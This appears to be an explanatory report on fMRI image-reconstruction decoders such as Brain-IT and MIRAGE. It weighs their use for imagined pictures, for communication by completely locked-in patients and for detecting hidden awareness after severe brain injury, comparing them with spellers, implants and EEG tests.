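MIRAGE is simpler than most recent decoders. It uses linear regression to predict image features from voxels. Its diffusion model receives a summary of the picture's content in only 768 numbers, features of a text description, and a coarse picture of the layout. MIRAGE generates 16 candidate images and keeps the one closest to another set of features decoded from the scan. This selection doesn't use the true picture, so it avoids the problem that Shirakawa and colleagues found in StableDiffusionReconstruction.

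Kneeland and colleagues replaced parts of their method one at a time to learn which mattered. Results got worse when they replaced the linear regression with the neural networks of MindEye1 or MindEye2, or used those decoders' larger sets of image features. Their explanation is that a flexible model with many outputs fits the fine structure of clean viewing data, then turns noise into false detail when the signal is weaker. Removing either the text or the image features hurt reconstructions of imagined images more than those of viewed images. The coarse picture helped even though imagery has poor spatial detail.

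Some of MIRAGE's lead could disappear with new pictures, because its developers chose the strength of its regression penalty by testing on imagery scans from the other four NSD volunteers, who had imagined the same 18 items. They had also seen how five other decoders performed on this benchmark before they designed MIRAGE.

Brain-IT has much in common with MindEye2, the decoder that failed. Beliy and colleagues took Brain-IT's main diffusion model from MindEye2, along with the large CLIP features that guide it. These features consist of 256 tokens of 1,664 numbers each, or about 426,000 numbers, compared with MIRAGE's 768. In the benchmark paper, Kneeland and colleagues attribute MindEye2's failure to these features, which "tend to break down" when decoded from imagery. Brain-IT also has no text features and uses a transformer where the more robust decoders use linear regression.

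Other parts of Brain-IT's design might protect it. After an initial stage, its developers trained the transformer and the diffusion model together, which let the features shift from standard CLIP features toward ones the brain data could support. Its structural branch resembles iCNN, which also searches for an image with the right VGG features and held up moderately well. MindEye1 shows that a nonlinear decoder can succeed. Brain-IT would probably lose more accuracy than MIRAGE, but we can't tell from these comparisons whether it would collapse as MindEye2 did.

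The MIRAGE paper reports no imagery result for Brain-IT, and neither does *Seeing Without Seeing*, which covers literature found up to September 30, 2026. A viewing decoder can be run on the benchmark, as the developers of at least one other model did in *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025).

Brain-IT's one-hour calibration may not work for imagined images. MindEye2 also learns from several people so that it needs less data from a new one, and in the benchmark paper this approach transferred poorly to mental images. Kneeland and colleagues write in the MIRAGE paper that current methods designed to need little data struggle with mental images, though they expect future ones to do better. Patients who can spend only an hour in the scanner would depend on that improvement.

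### Two other routes

Before NSD-Imagery, the best-known reconstructions of imagined pictures came from Koide-Majima and colleagues in 2024. They used Deeprecon, in which three people memorized 25 pictures (10 natural and 15 artificial) and later imagined them when they saw a word. The scanner had a 3-tesla magnet. As in NSD-Imagery, the decoders learned only from scans recorded while people viewed pictures.

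Their method is Bayesian, meaning that it weighs two things against each other: how well a candidate picture fits the brain data, and how plausible it is as a picture. The brain data provide predicted VGG and CLIP features, and an image generator called VQGAN provides the plausibility. The program searches for an image that does well on both. *Seeing Without Seeing* gives the results as two-way identification scores:

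| Method | Natural, seen | Natural, imagined | Artificial, seen | Artificial, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koide-Majima and colleagues | 90.7% | 75.6% | 89.6% | 72.9% |
| iCNN, as they re-ran it | 64.3% | 50.4% | 66.7% | 51.4% |

The new method's apparent success after an earlier failure rests on a flawed comparison. Each method was scored with its own similarity measure, built from the same kind of features that the method tries to match. Shirakawa and colleagues called this circular in a 2025 reanalysis and raised concerns about selective reporting from multiple runs. The low scores for iCNN are also suspicious, because human raters in the original 2019 study matched its reconstructions of imagined shapes to the right shape 83.2% of the time. The work is still a useful precedent because of its artificial pictures. They look nothing like the natural photographs the decoder learned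 from, so it could not get them right by producing a familiar scene.

Horikawa's "mind captioning," published in 2025, produces sentences instead of pictures, describing videos that people are watching or recalling. Sentences suit imagery better in one respect, because brain signals preserve the subject of a mental image better than its layout. A sentence can also omit details the decoder can't recover, such as the color of a cup, whereas a picture has to show some color. Kneeland and colleagues concede that a decoder that produces words could provide much of the communicative value of imagery reconstruction, but argue that pictures would still add something, such as how a particular person visualizes an idea.

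### A red cup in Brain-IT

Suppose a volunteer in the scanner imagines a red cup on cue. The cue provides the start time that Brain-IT's input requires. Researchers rescale the voxel responses, as Kneeland and colleagues did for each run, so that the responses vary about as much as they do during viewing. But rescaling amplifies the noise along with the signal.

When a person imagines a red cup, the Brain-IT voxel clusters dominated by higher visual areas probably carry some trace of a cup, while those dominated by early visual areas carry a blurred trace of something red, or mostly noise. Brain-IT summarizes its 128 clusters as tokens. Noise can give the wrong voxels more influence on these tokens, which can change what the tokens represent as well as their strength.

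The structural branch cannot leave part of the image blank. If the early visual signal is good enough, the coarse picture contains a reddish patch in roughly the right place. If not, the picture still contains patches, but noise determines their color and position.

In the semantic branch, a weak trace of a cup may come out as a meal, because cups in COCO photographs often stand on tables among plates and food. The diffusion model then treats any patch that survives from the coarse picture as part of the layout. The possible results, going by the design and not by any experiment, include these:

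| Coarse picture | Semantic features | Final picture |
|---|---|---|
| Red patch | Cup | A red cup, perhaps of the wrong shape |
| Noise | Cup | A white mug on a breakfast table |
| Red patch | Wrong object | A tomato or a stop sign |
| Noise | No clear object | An ordinary scene typical of the training photographs |

All four would look like photographs. The white mug is the most misleading. Anyone who knew that the volunteer had imagined a cup would count it as a success, even though the generator added the color, the table and the breakfast.

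Researchers can't be sure exactly what cup a volunteer imagined, so they can compare the reconstruction only with the cup they asked the volunteer to imagine. *Seeing Without Seeing* shows that, for any proper measure of distance between pictures, this can make the score wrong by as much as the difference between the two cups. Nobody can measure that difference, and averaging more attempts doesn't remove it.

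### The experiment that would settle it

The first stage requires no new scanning. Someone with the trained model could extract the same 40,000 voxels from the NSD-Imagery session, run Brain-IT on them with all its parameters frozen, and have people rate the results as before. They would need to start with the viewing runs to check that the model works on a new session. Scores near MIRAGE's 74% on imagined shapes and 83% on complex pictures would mean that Brain-IT transfers about as well as the best decoder on the benchmark, while scores near MindEye2's 50% and 65% would mean that it transfers less well. Repeating the analysis with one, four and 16 attempts per item would show how much the results depend on averaging, and scoring the coarse pictures separately would show which branch fails.

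A control that *Seeing Without Seeing* proposes would show how much of the result comes from the brain. Researchers feed the model a scan from a different item, keep everything else the same, and calculate

Λ = score with the right scan − score with the wrong scan

If Λ is near zero, the reconstruction's resemblance to the imagined image comes from the generator rather than the scan. The wrong scan should come from an item of the same kind, such as a bar at another angle, because otherwise a decoder that recovers only the category would pass the test.

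NSD-Imagery can't show whether Brain-IT could reconstruct a picture a person makes up, and its 18 items are too few to train on. New imagery datasets include *AVID* (2026), which uses sounds to prompt mental images in a 5-tesla scanner. A decisive experiment would still require people to imagine pictures that nobody has seen. *Seeing Without Seeing* suggests describing new combinations of familiar things, such as a red circle above a blue square, and building the target image from the description afterward.

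To test Brain-IT on imagined images, researchers could recruit people from outside NSD, calibrate the model with an hour of viewing, and then ask each person to imagine a red cup to the left of a blue plate. Raters would compare each reconstruction with the target and with an alternative that differs in one respect: a white cup, a red bowl, or the cup on the right. The volunteers should vary in how vividly they imagine things and include some with aphantasia. If raters chose the target more often than chance only when the alternative was a bowl, Brain-IT would have recovered just the kind of object. To reconstruct the imagined picture, it would also have to beat chance on color and position.

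## Communicating with fully paralyzed people

The main causes of locked-in syndrome are damage to the pons (part of the brainstem), some other severe brain injuries, and advanced ALS (Séguin, Maby and colleagues, 2024, *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*). People who can still move their eyes can use them to communicate. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French journalist who had a brainstem stroke in the 1990s, wrote a book by blinking his left eye while a helper recited the alphabet. Today, people in his position can often select words on a screen with devices that track eye movements or other small muscle movements (Scientific American, *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech*).

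People with the complete form have lost that option too, and doctors may not be able to tell that they are conscious.

The line between the two forms is blurred. Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, note that doctors have no universally accepted definition of the complete form and in practice diagnose it when a person has no means of communication left. The man they studied had ALS and could no longer communicate with his eyes. Their recordings showed a difference between his attempts at "yes" and "no," but only across tens of attempts, too many for conversation. A more sensitive device might have let him communicate, and he would then no longer have counted as completely locked-in.

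A picture decoder offers little to someone who can use an eye tracker, which works at home without a scanner. It could help people with complete locked-in syndrome, especially those who cannot have a brain implant or do not want one.

### What a message requires

To communicate through image reconstruction, a fully paralyzed patient has to control something mentally, either by imagining a picture or by paying attention to one of several things presented together. Reconstructing a picture the patient is looking at communicates nothing, because whoever put it on the screen already knows what it is. If the patient could choose which picture to look at, an eye tracker could detect the choice without any reconstruction.

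Attention is the easier of the two to decode. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (Iyer, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent studies already decode, during the scan, whether a person is attending to a face or a scene. A clinician could assign "yes" to the face and "no" to the scene. Reading the answer would take only a classifier with two outputs, so there would be no need to reconstruct the picture.

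Imagery is closer to what the proposals for Brain-IT describe. A thirsty patient would have to wait for a cue, because Brain-IT needs the start time of the brain response, and then picture a glass of water for several seconds. The decoder would have to turn the scanner's recording into a picture soon enough for a conversation. Someone would then have to interpret the picture, because a glass could mean that the patient is thirsty, wants someone to move the glass, or was remembering dinner.

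Brain-IT produces a picture from any scan it receives, even if the patient is asleep or thinking about something else. The patient therefore needs a reliable yes/no signal to confirm or reject the interpretation. A patient with such a signal can already communicate slowly without a picture decoder, so the decoder would be worth using only if it made communication faster or easier.

### Calibrating a patient who cannot see well

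Iyer and colleagues calibrated a system similar to Brain-IT by having a healthy participant look at known pictures. He kept his eyes on a small red dot and pressed a button after each picture to report whether he had seen it before. A fully paralyzed person could skip the button, which served only to keep the participant attentive, but would still have to see the pictures clearly and hold a steady gaze.

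The man in Chaudhary and colleagues' study stopped using an eye tracker in August 2017 because he could not fix his gaze, about 18 months before he lost his last means of communication. His corneas dried out, which blurred his vision, and he later lost the ability to open his eyes. In one of the messages he eventually spelled, he asked everybody to put gel on his eye more often.

When a patient's gaze drifts, the picture falls on a different part of the retina, and the early visual cortex responds as if the picture had moved. Blurred vision removes fine edges. In both cases, the calibration data would pair the original picture with the brain's response to a shifted or blurred version of it. This would probably affect Brain-IT's structural branch most, because that branch depends on where things are in the image. The semantic branch might be less affected, but nobody has tested either one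 on people with poor eyesight.

People with ALS, the group named in CORDIS's description of the lab's grant, could calibrate the model while they still see well, since they usually have some warning before paralysis, unlike people who have a stroke. However, the scans might be years old by the time a patient needed them, and the disease could have changed the brain's responses. Another approach is to train a decoder on what patients imagine when they hear a word, which requires no eyesight but loses the benefit of Brain-IT's short calibration.

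Communication systems for fully paralyzed people often don't rely on vision at all. *An auditory multiclass brain-computer interface with natural stimuli* (Simon, Käthner and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that uses animal voices from different directions to represent the rows and columns of a grid of letters.

### Reconstruction within seconds

Iyer and colleagues have shown that a decoder similar to Brain-IT can work while the person is still in the scanner. They used a 3-tesla scanner, a type that tens of thousands of hospitals and universities have, and a reduced version of MindEye2 trained on data from seven NSD volunteers. The only participant was a healthy 23-year-old co-author. He viewed pictures for about an hour to calibrate the model. In a second session, the system displayed its reconstructions soon after he saw each picture.

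In the fastest version, the system waits 7.9 seconds after a picture appears for the blood-oxygen response to build up. It then takes about a second to estimate the voxels' responses and 4.6 seconds to generate an image. If it only has to choose the right picture from a list of candidates, it skips the image generator and finishes in about 10 seconds.

The researchers measured accuracy by rerunning the recorded session as if it were live. They varied how long the system waited before it analyzed a response:

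| Version | Delay | Right picture chosen from 50 | Two-way identification (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 14.5 seconds | 36% | 62.9% |
| Slow | 36 seconds | 58% | 63.7% |
| End of run | 2.7 minutes | 66% | 65.0% |
| Offline, one showing | About a day | 76% | 72.1% |
| Offline, three showings averaged | About a day | 90% | 75.4% |

Guessing would score 2% when choosing among 50 pictures and 50% in two-way identification. The fast system was therefore much better at recognizing a picture from a list than at reconstructing one. With only two candidates, it chose correctly 90.6% of the time. This favors using a menu of known pictures for communication over open-ended reconstruction.

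d'Oleire Uquillas, in *Reading Minds (Almost)*, an account on a Princeton blog, gives an idea of the quality: for a skier in a red jacket, the system might show a person-shaped figure in red surrounded by snow. Iyer and colleagues themselves say that their reconstructions clearly lack a high degree of fidelity.

The researchers also repeated the analysis on recordings of an NSD volunteer. The reconstruction scores followed the same trend, but the scores for choosing among 50 pictures were identical to the Princeton participant's in all three live versions. A copying error seems more likely than two different brains producing identical scores. The evidence for live picture selection therefore comes from one healthy person looking at pictures.

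Iyer and colleagues suggest that newer decoders could replace MindEye2 in their system, and cite Brain-IT as one that transfers better to new people. But Brain-IT's structural branch adjusts each image over 2,000 rounds, so someone would have to measure the delay this adds.

### Brain-IT-VQA

Irani's lab has built a version of Brain-IT that answers questions about what a person saw without reconstructing the image. *Brain-IT-VQA* (Beliy, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2026) connects the part of Brain-IT that processes voxel clusters to InstructBLIP, an existing model that answers questions about images (visual question answering, or VQA). The decoder converts a scan into the kind of input that InstructBLIP would normally compute from an image, and a language model then answers in words. Once the scanner has recorded the response, answering 20 questions about it takes a tenth of a second.

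The model's developers trained it only to answer questions about the picture a person saw. If a nurse typed "Are you in pain?", the answer would still be based on the picture. A patient could use the model only indirectly, by imagining something and having the software check whether the image contains food, a person or a vehicle.

The developers tested the model on the four NSD volunteers with complete recordings, using questions that another AI model had generated from the photographs. It answered 73.8% of them correctly. They also ran it without any brain data to find out how often it could guess the answer from the question:

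| Question about the picture | With the scan | Without the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Is it indoors or outdoors? | 93.0% | 50.0% |
| Is there an animal? | 89.6% | 52.6% |
| Which animal? | 62.3% | 7.7% |
| How many are there? | 71.6% | 41.9% |
| Which food? | 54.0% | 21.0% |
| What color is it? | 47.8% | 41.8% |

The model relies heavily on the scan to answer questions about what is in the picture, but hardly uses it to answer questions about color. If a patient wanted the red blanket instead of the blue one, the model's answer about the color would be based largely on which colors are common in photographs. The model also answers when it has no scan, so a fluent reply isn't evidence that the patient was trying to communicate.

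Decoding answers directly from brain activity was more accurate than answering from reconstructed pictures. On a standard set of questions about the pictures one volunteer viewed, Brain-IT-VQA scored 57.0%, while InstructBLIP scored 52.8% when given Brain-IT's reconstructions and 72.3% when given the original photographs. Decoding answers would therefore probably work better for patients than showing a nurse a reconstructed picture. The paper reports no test on imagined pictures.

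### How much information a choice carries

Researchers compare communication systems by their information transfer rate, which takes into account the number of options and the number of errors. Chaudhary and colleagues use the standard formula for the information in one choice, measured in bits:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

N is the number of options and P is the probability that the system selects the one the person intended. The formula assumes that the person uses all options equally often and that, when the system makes an error, it is equally likely to select any of the wrong options. One bit is the information in a yes/no answer that is always right.

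For a yes/no question with 90% accuracy, N is 2 and P is 0.9:

B = 1 + 0.9 × (−0.152) + 0.1 × (−3.322) = 0.53 bits

One error in ten answers thus removes almost half of the information. At 70% accuracy, only 0.12 bits remain, and at 50% nothing does.

Now suppose the patient chooses among eight imagined pictures, such as a glass of water, a bed, a face and a television. A perfect decoder would convey 3 bits per choice. Nobody has measured Brain-IT's accuracy on this task, but the best decoder on the NSD-Imagery benchmark, MIRAGE, matched imagined complex pictures correctly in 83% of two-way comparisons. If the errors follow a bell curve, that corresponds to choosing the right picture out of eight about half the time:

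B = 3 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−3.807) = 0.60 bits

This estimate is probably too high for a single attempt, because MIRAGE's scores come from averages of repeated attempts. It could be too low for pictures chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Reddy and colleagues' imagery classifiers were right half the time with four kinds of object, which gives a measured value of 0.21 bits.

The next table assumes one choice every 30 seconds, which leaves time for a spoken cue, several seconds of imagining and the slow response of the blood:

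| Choice | Accuracy | Bits per choice | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 70% | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Yes/no | 90% | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| Eight pictures | 50% | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| Eight pictures | 80% | 1.72 | 3.4 |
| Eight pictures | 100% | 3.00 | 6.0 |

Choosing among eight pictures at 50% accuracy conveys slightly more information than answering a yes/no question at 90%, but a patient would find it much harder to use because half of the requests would be wrong. Letting the patient accept or reject each choice with a yes/no signal that is 90% accurate would reduce these errors, though each confirmation takes another half minute. If the decoder picks the right picture half the time, one in ten accepted requests is still wrong, and half of all attempts end in rejection. If it picks the right picture 80% of the time, fewer than 3% of accepted requests are wrong.

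### Spelling with a scanner

Fourteen years before the publicity about Brain-IT, Sorger and colleagues (2012) built a system at Maastricht University that let healthy volunteers spell words in an fMRI scanner, without reconstructing images. The volunteers looked at a grid of 27 squares, one for each letter and one for a space. To select a square, they performed one of three mental tasks, such as silent calculation, after one of three delays and for one of three durations, which gave a different combination for each of the 27 squares.

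In an example from Jabr, a journalist who covered the study, mental calculation that began after 20 seconds and lasted 10 seconds meant O, while the same task lasting 30 seconds meant Q. fMRI's slowness is a minor problem for this design because differences of 10 seconds are easy to detect, even in a signal that takes several seconds to build.

The system identified 82% of letters correctly, and people could usually guess the rest. Scientific American's *New Brain-Machine Spelling Device Could Help the Paralyzed Communicate* reports that a volunteer, asked to name the last movie they had watched, spelled "TOPFUN" for *Top Gun*. By the formula above, each letter carried about 3.2 bits. A Q takes 50 seconds, plus the time the blood response needs to settle. At roughly a minute per letter, the system would convey about 3 bits per minute. A choice among eight imagined pictures would need almost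 80% accuracy to match that rate.

The squares could also hold pictures. The magazine suggested icons of food and drinks, so that a patient could choose a meal. This would do much of what people hope a picture decoder will do, without requiring the patient to imagine the food clearly enough for a computer to recognize it.

*Magnetic resonance imaging at 9.4 T* reports that the Maastricht group later tested an improved version in a 9.4-tesla scanner, again with healthy people, this time eight. A completely locked-in patient would need a spoken version of the grid and would have to keep track of the timing by ear. The method needs little training but requires concentration for up to a minute per letter.

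### Implants that decode speech

Implants are far faster for people who can still try to speak. They record from the surface of the brain or from inside it, usually in the motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) describes a man in his forties with ALS and severely impaired speech. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in his motor cortex. On the second day of use, with less than two hours of total training data, the system decoded his attempts to speak with 90.2% accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. With more training data, accuracy rose to 97.5% and was still at that level more than eight months after the operation.

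Attempting to speak is tiring for many patients. In a 2025 study in *Cell*, Erin Kunz of Stanford University and colleagues decoded sentences that four people with implants only imagined saying. Three of them had ALS and one had had a brainstem stroke. Scientific American reports that the participants could communicate at 120 to 150 words per minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but gives no error rate. They could start and stop the transcription by thinking of a code phrase. A patient using Brain-IT would need a similar switch, which it currently lacks.

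In September 2026, NEWSru.co.il reported on an experimental implant from the University of California, San Francisco, that decodes speech and gestures at the same time. A single sheet of electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded activity in three paralyzed people as they tried to say phrases, nod, move an arm or change their facial expression. The system turned the attempted speech into text and had an avatar speak and gesture for them.

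These results do not show that a completely locked-in person could communicate as quickly. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that earlier implant users with ALS apparently kept at least some voluntary muscle control. The brain may respond differently after a long period in which intentions produce no movement. Some researchers have proposed that the intentions themselves fade.

### Evidence from completely locked-in patients

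The first prominent claim of success in this group did not hold up. *Brain-Computer Interface-Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) reported that four people with ALS, two completely locked in and two entering that state, had learned to answer yes/no questions. The researchers used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, a portable method that shines light through the skull to measure the same kind of blood-oxygen changes as fMRI. According to RealKM's *Brain power* (2018), all four answered correctly more than 70% of the time.

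Spüler (2019), in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, challenged the analysis and could not reproduce the result when he reanalyzed the data. A commission at the University of Tübingen then recommended retracting the paper. According to Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer*, the commission's findings included selective use of data, missing data and a failure to disclose data and scripts. The university found that two neuroscientists had committed misconduct but did not name them; the magazine identified one as Birbaumer, the paper's senior author. *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper in December 2019 (*Retraction*, 2019).

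This history matters for Brain-IT and any other blood-oxygen method because the 2017 study was the most direct evidence that blood-oxygen signals could restore communication in complete paralysis. Even the claimed accuracy of 70% would have been barely usable. If errors were independent, someone would have to ask the same question nine times and take the majority answer to reach about 90% accuracy.

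The better evidence comes from an implant study by some of the same researchers. In March 2019, surgeons placed two 64-electrode arrays in the motor areas of the man with ALS described earlier, who was then 33 or 34. The team asked him to imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot but found no consistent response, and almost three months passed without communication.

On day 86, the researchers switched to playing the patient a tone whose pitch rose and fell with the firing rate of a few of his neurons. He learned to raise the tone for "yes" and lower it for "no," and from day 106 he used these answers to select letters that a synthesized voice read aloud. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, a 2024 follow-up, explains that he had to make each selection twice, once to identify a letter and once to confirm it.

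He asked for goulash soup, for a beer and for his head to be higher when visitors came. He told his four-year-old son that he loved him and suggested a Disney film to watch together. He averaged 1.08 characters per minute, or 5.2 bits per minute.

Those averages cover only the sessions that produced intelligible text. The team held sessions on 135 days. On 28 of them the patient did not control the tone well enough to try spelling, and on another 63 he spelled nothing intelligible, which leaves 44 successful days. Three of the authors judged which messages were intelligible, and the study has only one patient, so an independent team should repeat it. Still, the messages are hard to explain as chance or wishful reading, because they are long, specific and often unexpected (he gave the researchers advice on their software).

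His case is discouraging for a decoder that relies on data from other people's brains. Imagining movements, which works for other patients, produced nothing useful in him, and he succeeded only after weeks of practice with immediate feedback. A patient in a scanner would hear the result of each attempt at least several seconds late and could practice only during appointments. fMRI might still detect activity that his electrodes missed, because they covered only two small patches of the brain and a scanner can cover all of it.

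### The case for avoiding surgery

In complete paralysis, implants allow faster communication than a scanner, but by much less than the results from speech decoders suggest. The implanted patient communicated at 5.2 bits per minute on his good days, and Sorger's healthy volunteers reached roughly 3 in a scanner, without an operation. Nobody knows how many completely locked-in patients could match the volunteers' rate, but the two rates are close enough to justify trying.

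A scanner also suits questions that a patient needs to answer only once. The man with ALS used his last eye movements to consent to the implant, because he and his family had planned ahead. Someone who is already completely locked in cannot consent this way. From a few reliable answers in a scanner, doctors could learn whether that person wants an operation, is in pain or wants treatment to continue. Researchers have used scanners to get yes/no answers from a few patients thought to be unconscious. Transporting a patient who depends on a ventilator is difficult but possible, since this man had an MRI scan before his surgery.

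Pictures could also help people whom speech implants cannot help. Alexander Huth, a brain-computer interface researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that the implants work only if a person can still turn an idea into a plan for saying it. Someone who has lost that ability, or cannot spell, might still be able to imagine a glass of water. Many such people are not fully paralyzed, though, and could point to a picture instead.

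A scanner is impractical for everyday conversation. Iyer and colleagues note that fMRI requires a visit for every session, while an implant can record continuously for years. *Brain-computer interface* (2026), a review for clinicians, describes people with ALS who used noninvasive EEG spellers at home for more than a year, although that does not show that the spellers would work for completely paralyzed people.

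The strongest argument against Brain-IT is that patients who benefit from a scanner may still not need a picture decoder. Researchers could test this with healthy volunteers who keep their eyes closed and imagine one of eight familiar things, once per cue, when they hear a cue. Brain-IT, calibrated on an hour of scans recorded while the volunteer viewed pictures, and a simple classifier, trained on an hour of the volunteer's own imagery, would decode the same scans. The volunteers would also select the same eight things using Sorger's timed mental tasks. Brain-IT would be worth trying with patients if it conveyed more bits per minute than both alternatives, or if it could recognize something outside the original eight.

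## Assessing patients with severe brain injuries

Jeffay suggested that Brain-IT could eventually help doctors find out whether a patient is conscious after a severe head injury, a stroke or a cardiac arrest. Doctors often don't know in these cases, whereas they have good reason to believe that a person gradually paralyzed by ALS is still conscious.

Doctors classify patients with severe brain injuries by their behavior. A patient in a coma does not open their eyes. In the vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness, the patient's eyes open for part of the day but the patient shows no sign of awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show some signs of awareness. Specialists add "minus" if these signs are limited to things like following a moving object with the eyes, and "plus" if the patient also follows commands or says something intelligible.

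The standard bedside examination, the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, scores responses to sounds, sights and spoken commands. Nearly all of these responses are movements, so a patient who understands "squeeze my hand" but cannot move their own hand appears not to understand. *Advancing the detection of hidden awareness following severe brain injury* estimates that doctors misdiagnose roughly 40% of minimally conscious patients as vegetative.

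Such a mistake can lead to a patient's death, because doctors and relatives consider the chance of recovery when they decide whether to continue life support. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) warn in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* that missing a patient's awareness could affect this decision and later care.

### Following commands without moving

The existing method is to ask the patient to perform a mental task and look for the resulting brain activity. Owen and colleagues published the first case in 2006. Their patient was a 23-year-old woman whose doctors had seen no sign of awareness in the five months since her injury. According to Scientific American's *Is Anybody in There?*, they first found that her brain responded to ordinary speech as healthy people's brains do. Because that response could be automatic, they then asked her to imagine playing tennis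 and, separately, walking through her home. Imagining tennis activated an area involved in planning movement, and imagining the walk activated areas involved in navigation. Both patterns looked like those of healthy volunteers.

Critics argued that hearing the words "tennis" and "house" might trigger these patterns without awareness. Owen's team disagreed in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007), citing additional data.

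Monti and colleagues provided a better answer in 2010. They tested 54 patients with disorders of consciousness, and five could produce the two patterns on request. One of the five then answered questions by imagining tennis for "yes" and moving around his house for "no." *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* reports that he answered five of six questions about his life correctly. The cue for every reply was the neutral word "answer," so the cue could not explain why he produced different patterns for different questions. Still, someone guessing would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, so the score alone is weak evidence.

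A patient who responds to commands with brain activity but not with movement has cognitive motor dissociation. In the largest study of this condition, Bodien and colleagues pooled data that six centers collected from 353 adults between 2006 and 2023. Each patient had a bedside examination and, within a week of it, a command-following test by fMRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 patients with no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded on at least one of these tests.

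| Group | Patients | Responded on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| No visible response to commands | 241 | 25% |
| – coma or vegetative state | 140 | 20% |
| – minimally conscious minus | 101 | 32% |
| – traumatic injury | 108 | 36% |
| – cardiac arrest or lack of oxygen | 45 | 9% |
| – fMRI only | 61 | 18% |
| – EEG only | 101 | 13% |
| – both tests | 79 | 46% |
| Visible response to commands | 112 | 38% |

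People often quote the 25% figure loosely. For example, *Can she hear me?*, a paper on suffering in these patients, applies it to the vegetative state, but the rate among patients in a coma or vegetative state was 20%. The study used a convenience sample, and the rate varied from 2% to 45% between centers.

The method's main weakness is that it misses many aware patients. As the last row shows, the tests missed 62% of the 112 patients who could follow commands or speak at the bedside. Even healthy volunteers sometimes fail the tests. Bodien and colleagues note that the tasks require minutes of sustained attention and memory, and that the centers set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives. If the tests missed the same share of aware patients among those with no visible response, about 65% of that group would be aware. That estimate is probably too high because the two groups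 differ in many ways, but the true figure could be well above 25%.

fMRI and EEG also agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. The patients' alertness may have changed between tests, or the tests may measure different abilities. Some positives could be false: if each test had a 5% false-positive rate, the roughly 320 assessments would produce about 16. That is too few to explain 60 cases, although repeated attempts would raise the number.

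### Columbia's tests in intensive care

Jan Claassen's group at Columbia University uses EEG, which staff can record at the bedside. In a 2019 study, the group applied machine learning to recordings from 104 unresponsive patients and found covert responses to commands in 15%, according to the university's *Hidden consciousness detectable EEG just days after brain injury*. A year after their injuries, 44% of those who had responded could function independently for at least eight hours a day, compared with 14% of the others, so a negative result did not rule out recovery. Inside Precision Medicine's *Covert brain activity predicts recovery after acute brain injury* reports that in a later study of 193 patients, covert responses to commands predicted recovery better than the patient's age or the cause or extent of the injury.

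In October 2026, the university's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* announced a further study, published in the journal *Brain*. According to Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026), 41 unresponsive patients heard a beeping tone through headphones a few days after their injuries. A recorded voice asked them to change the tone's frequency by trying to open and close their hands, and a computer adjusted it according to their EEG. After brief training, about one in three could control the tone, including every patient in whom a separate test had detected cognitive motor dissociation. Lenz's *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* (2026) reports that patients who could control the tone later recovered much more often than those who could not.

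Controlling a tone is not yet communication, because the patients were not answering questions. Claassen calls the system a first step and hopes that patients will eventually use it to report pain or hunger. A patient who fails to control such a tone may still be aware. In a small earlier trial of a similar system, all five healthy volunteers succeeded, but only five of 14 conscious patients in intensive care did.

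### What the guidelines recommend

The three main guidelines, which all predate Brain-IT, recommend the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised as the preferred bedside assessment but differ on fMRI and EEG. As Bodien and colleagues summarize them, the American guideline of 2018 and the European Academy of Neurology's guideline of 2020 support using both techniques to look for cognitive motor dissociation. Britain's Royal College of Physicians said in 2020 that the techniques need more research before they enter routine practice. Few hospitals can offer them.

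### Brain-IT at the patient's side

Beliy and colleagues cite the Owen and Monti studies when they mention disorders of consciousness. Both studies depended on patients following commands, whereas Brain-IT would test whether the brain responds to pictures.

Staff would first place the patient in the scanner and show them known pictures for about an hour to calibrate the model. In the calibration session for a similar system by Iyer and colleagues, a healthy volunteer saw 693 pictures in 11 runs, each picture for three seconds with a one-second gap. A patient would not have to understand anything, but would have to keep their eyes open and look at the same spot throughout.

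Many vegetative patients can't keep their eyes steadily on an image. Examiners use steady fixation and following objects with the eyes as signs to diagnose a minimally conscious state. The patients who could give Brain-IT good data are therefore often those in whom a careful bedside examination would already have found signs of awareness. For the others, researchers could film the eyes and discard scans recorded while the patient was looking away, but collecting enough data would then take longer.

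After researchers fit the voxel embeddings to these scans, the patient looks at new pictures, and Brain-IT reconstructs them. As with imagined pictures, researchers would also have to run the model on scans from the wrong pictures as a control, because only the difference in scores would give information about the patient's brain.

### What a good reconstruction would prove

If Brain-IT reconstructed new pictures better than this control, the patient's eyes and visual pathways would be working, and the visual cortex would be responding differently to different pictures. That is useful to know, but it would not show that the patient experienced the pictures.

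The visual cortex can process a good deal without awareness. In the 1950s and 1960s, Hubel and Wiesel discovered in anesthetized cats that neurons there respond to edges at particular angles. In 2005, Haynes and Rees used fMRI to decode the orientation of striped patterns that volunteers could not see because another image masked them. Higher areas respond to unseen pictures too. In a 2002 experiment, Moutoussis and Zeki showed the same face or house to both eyes but in opposite colors, so the images canceled out and the volunteers saw neither. The areas that prefer faces or houses still responded, though less strongly than to visible pictures.

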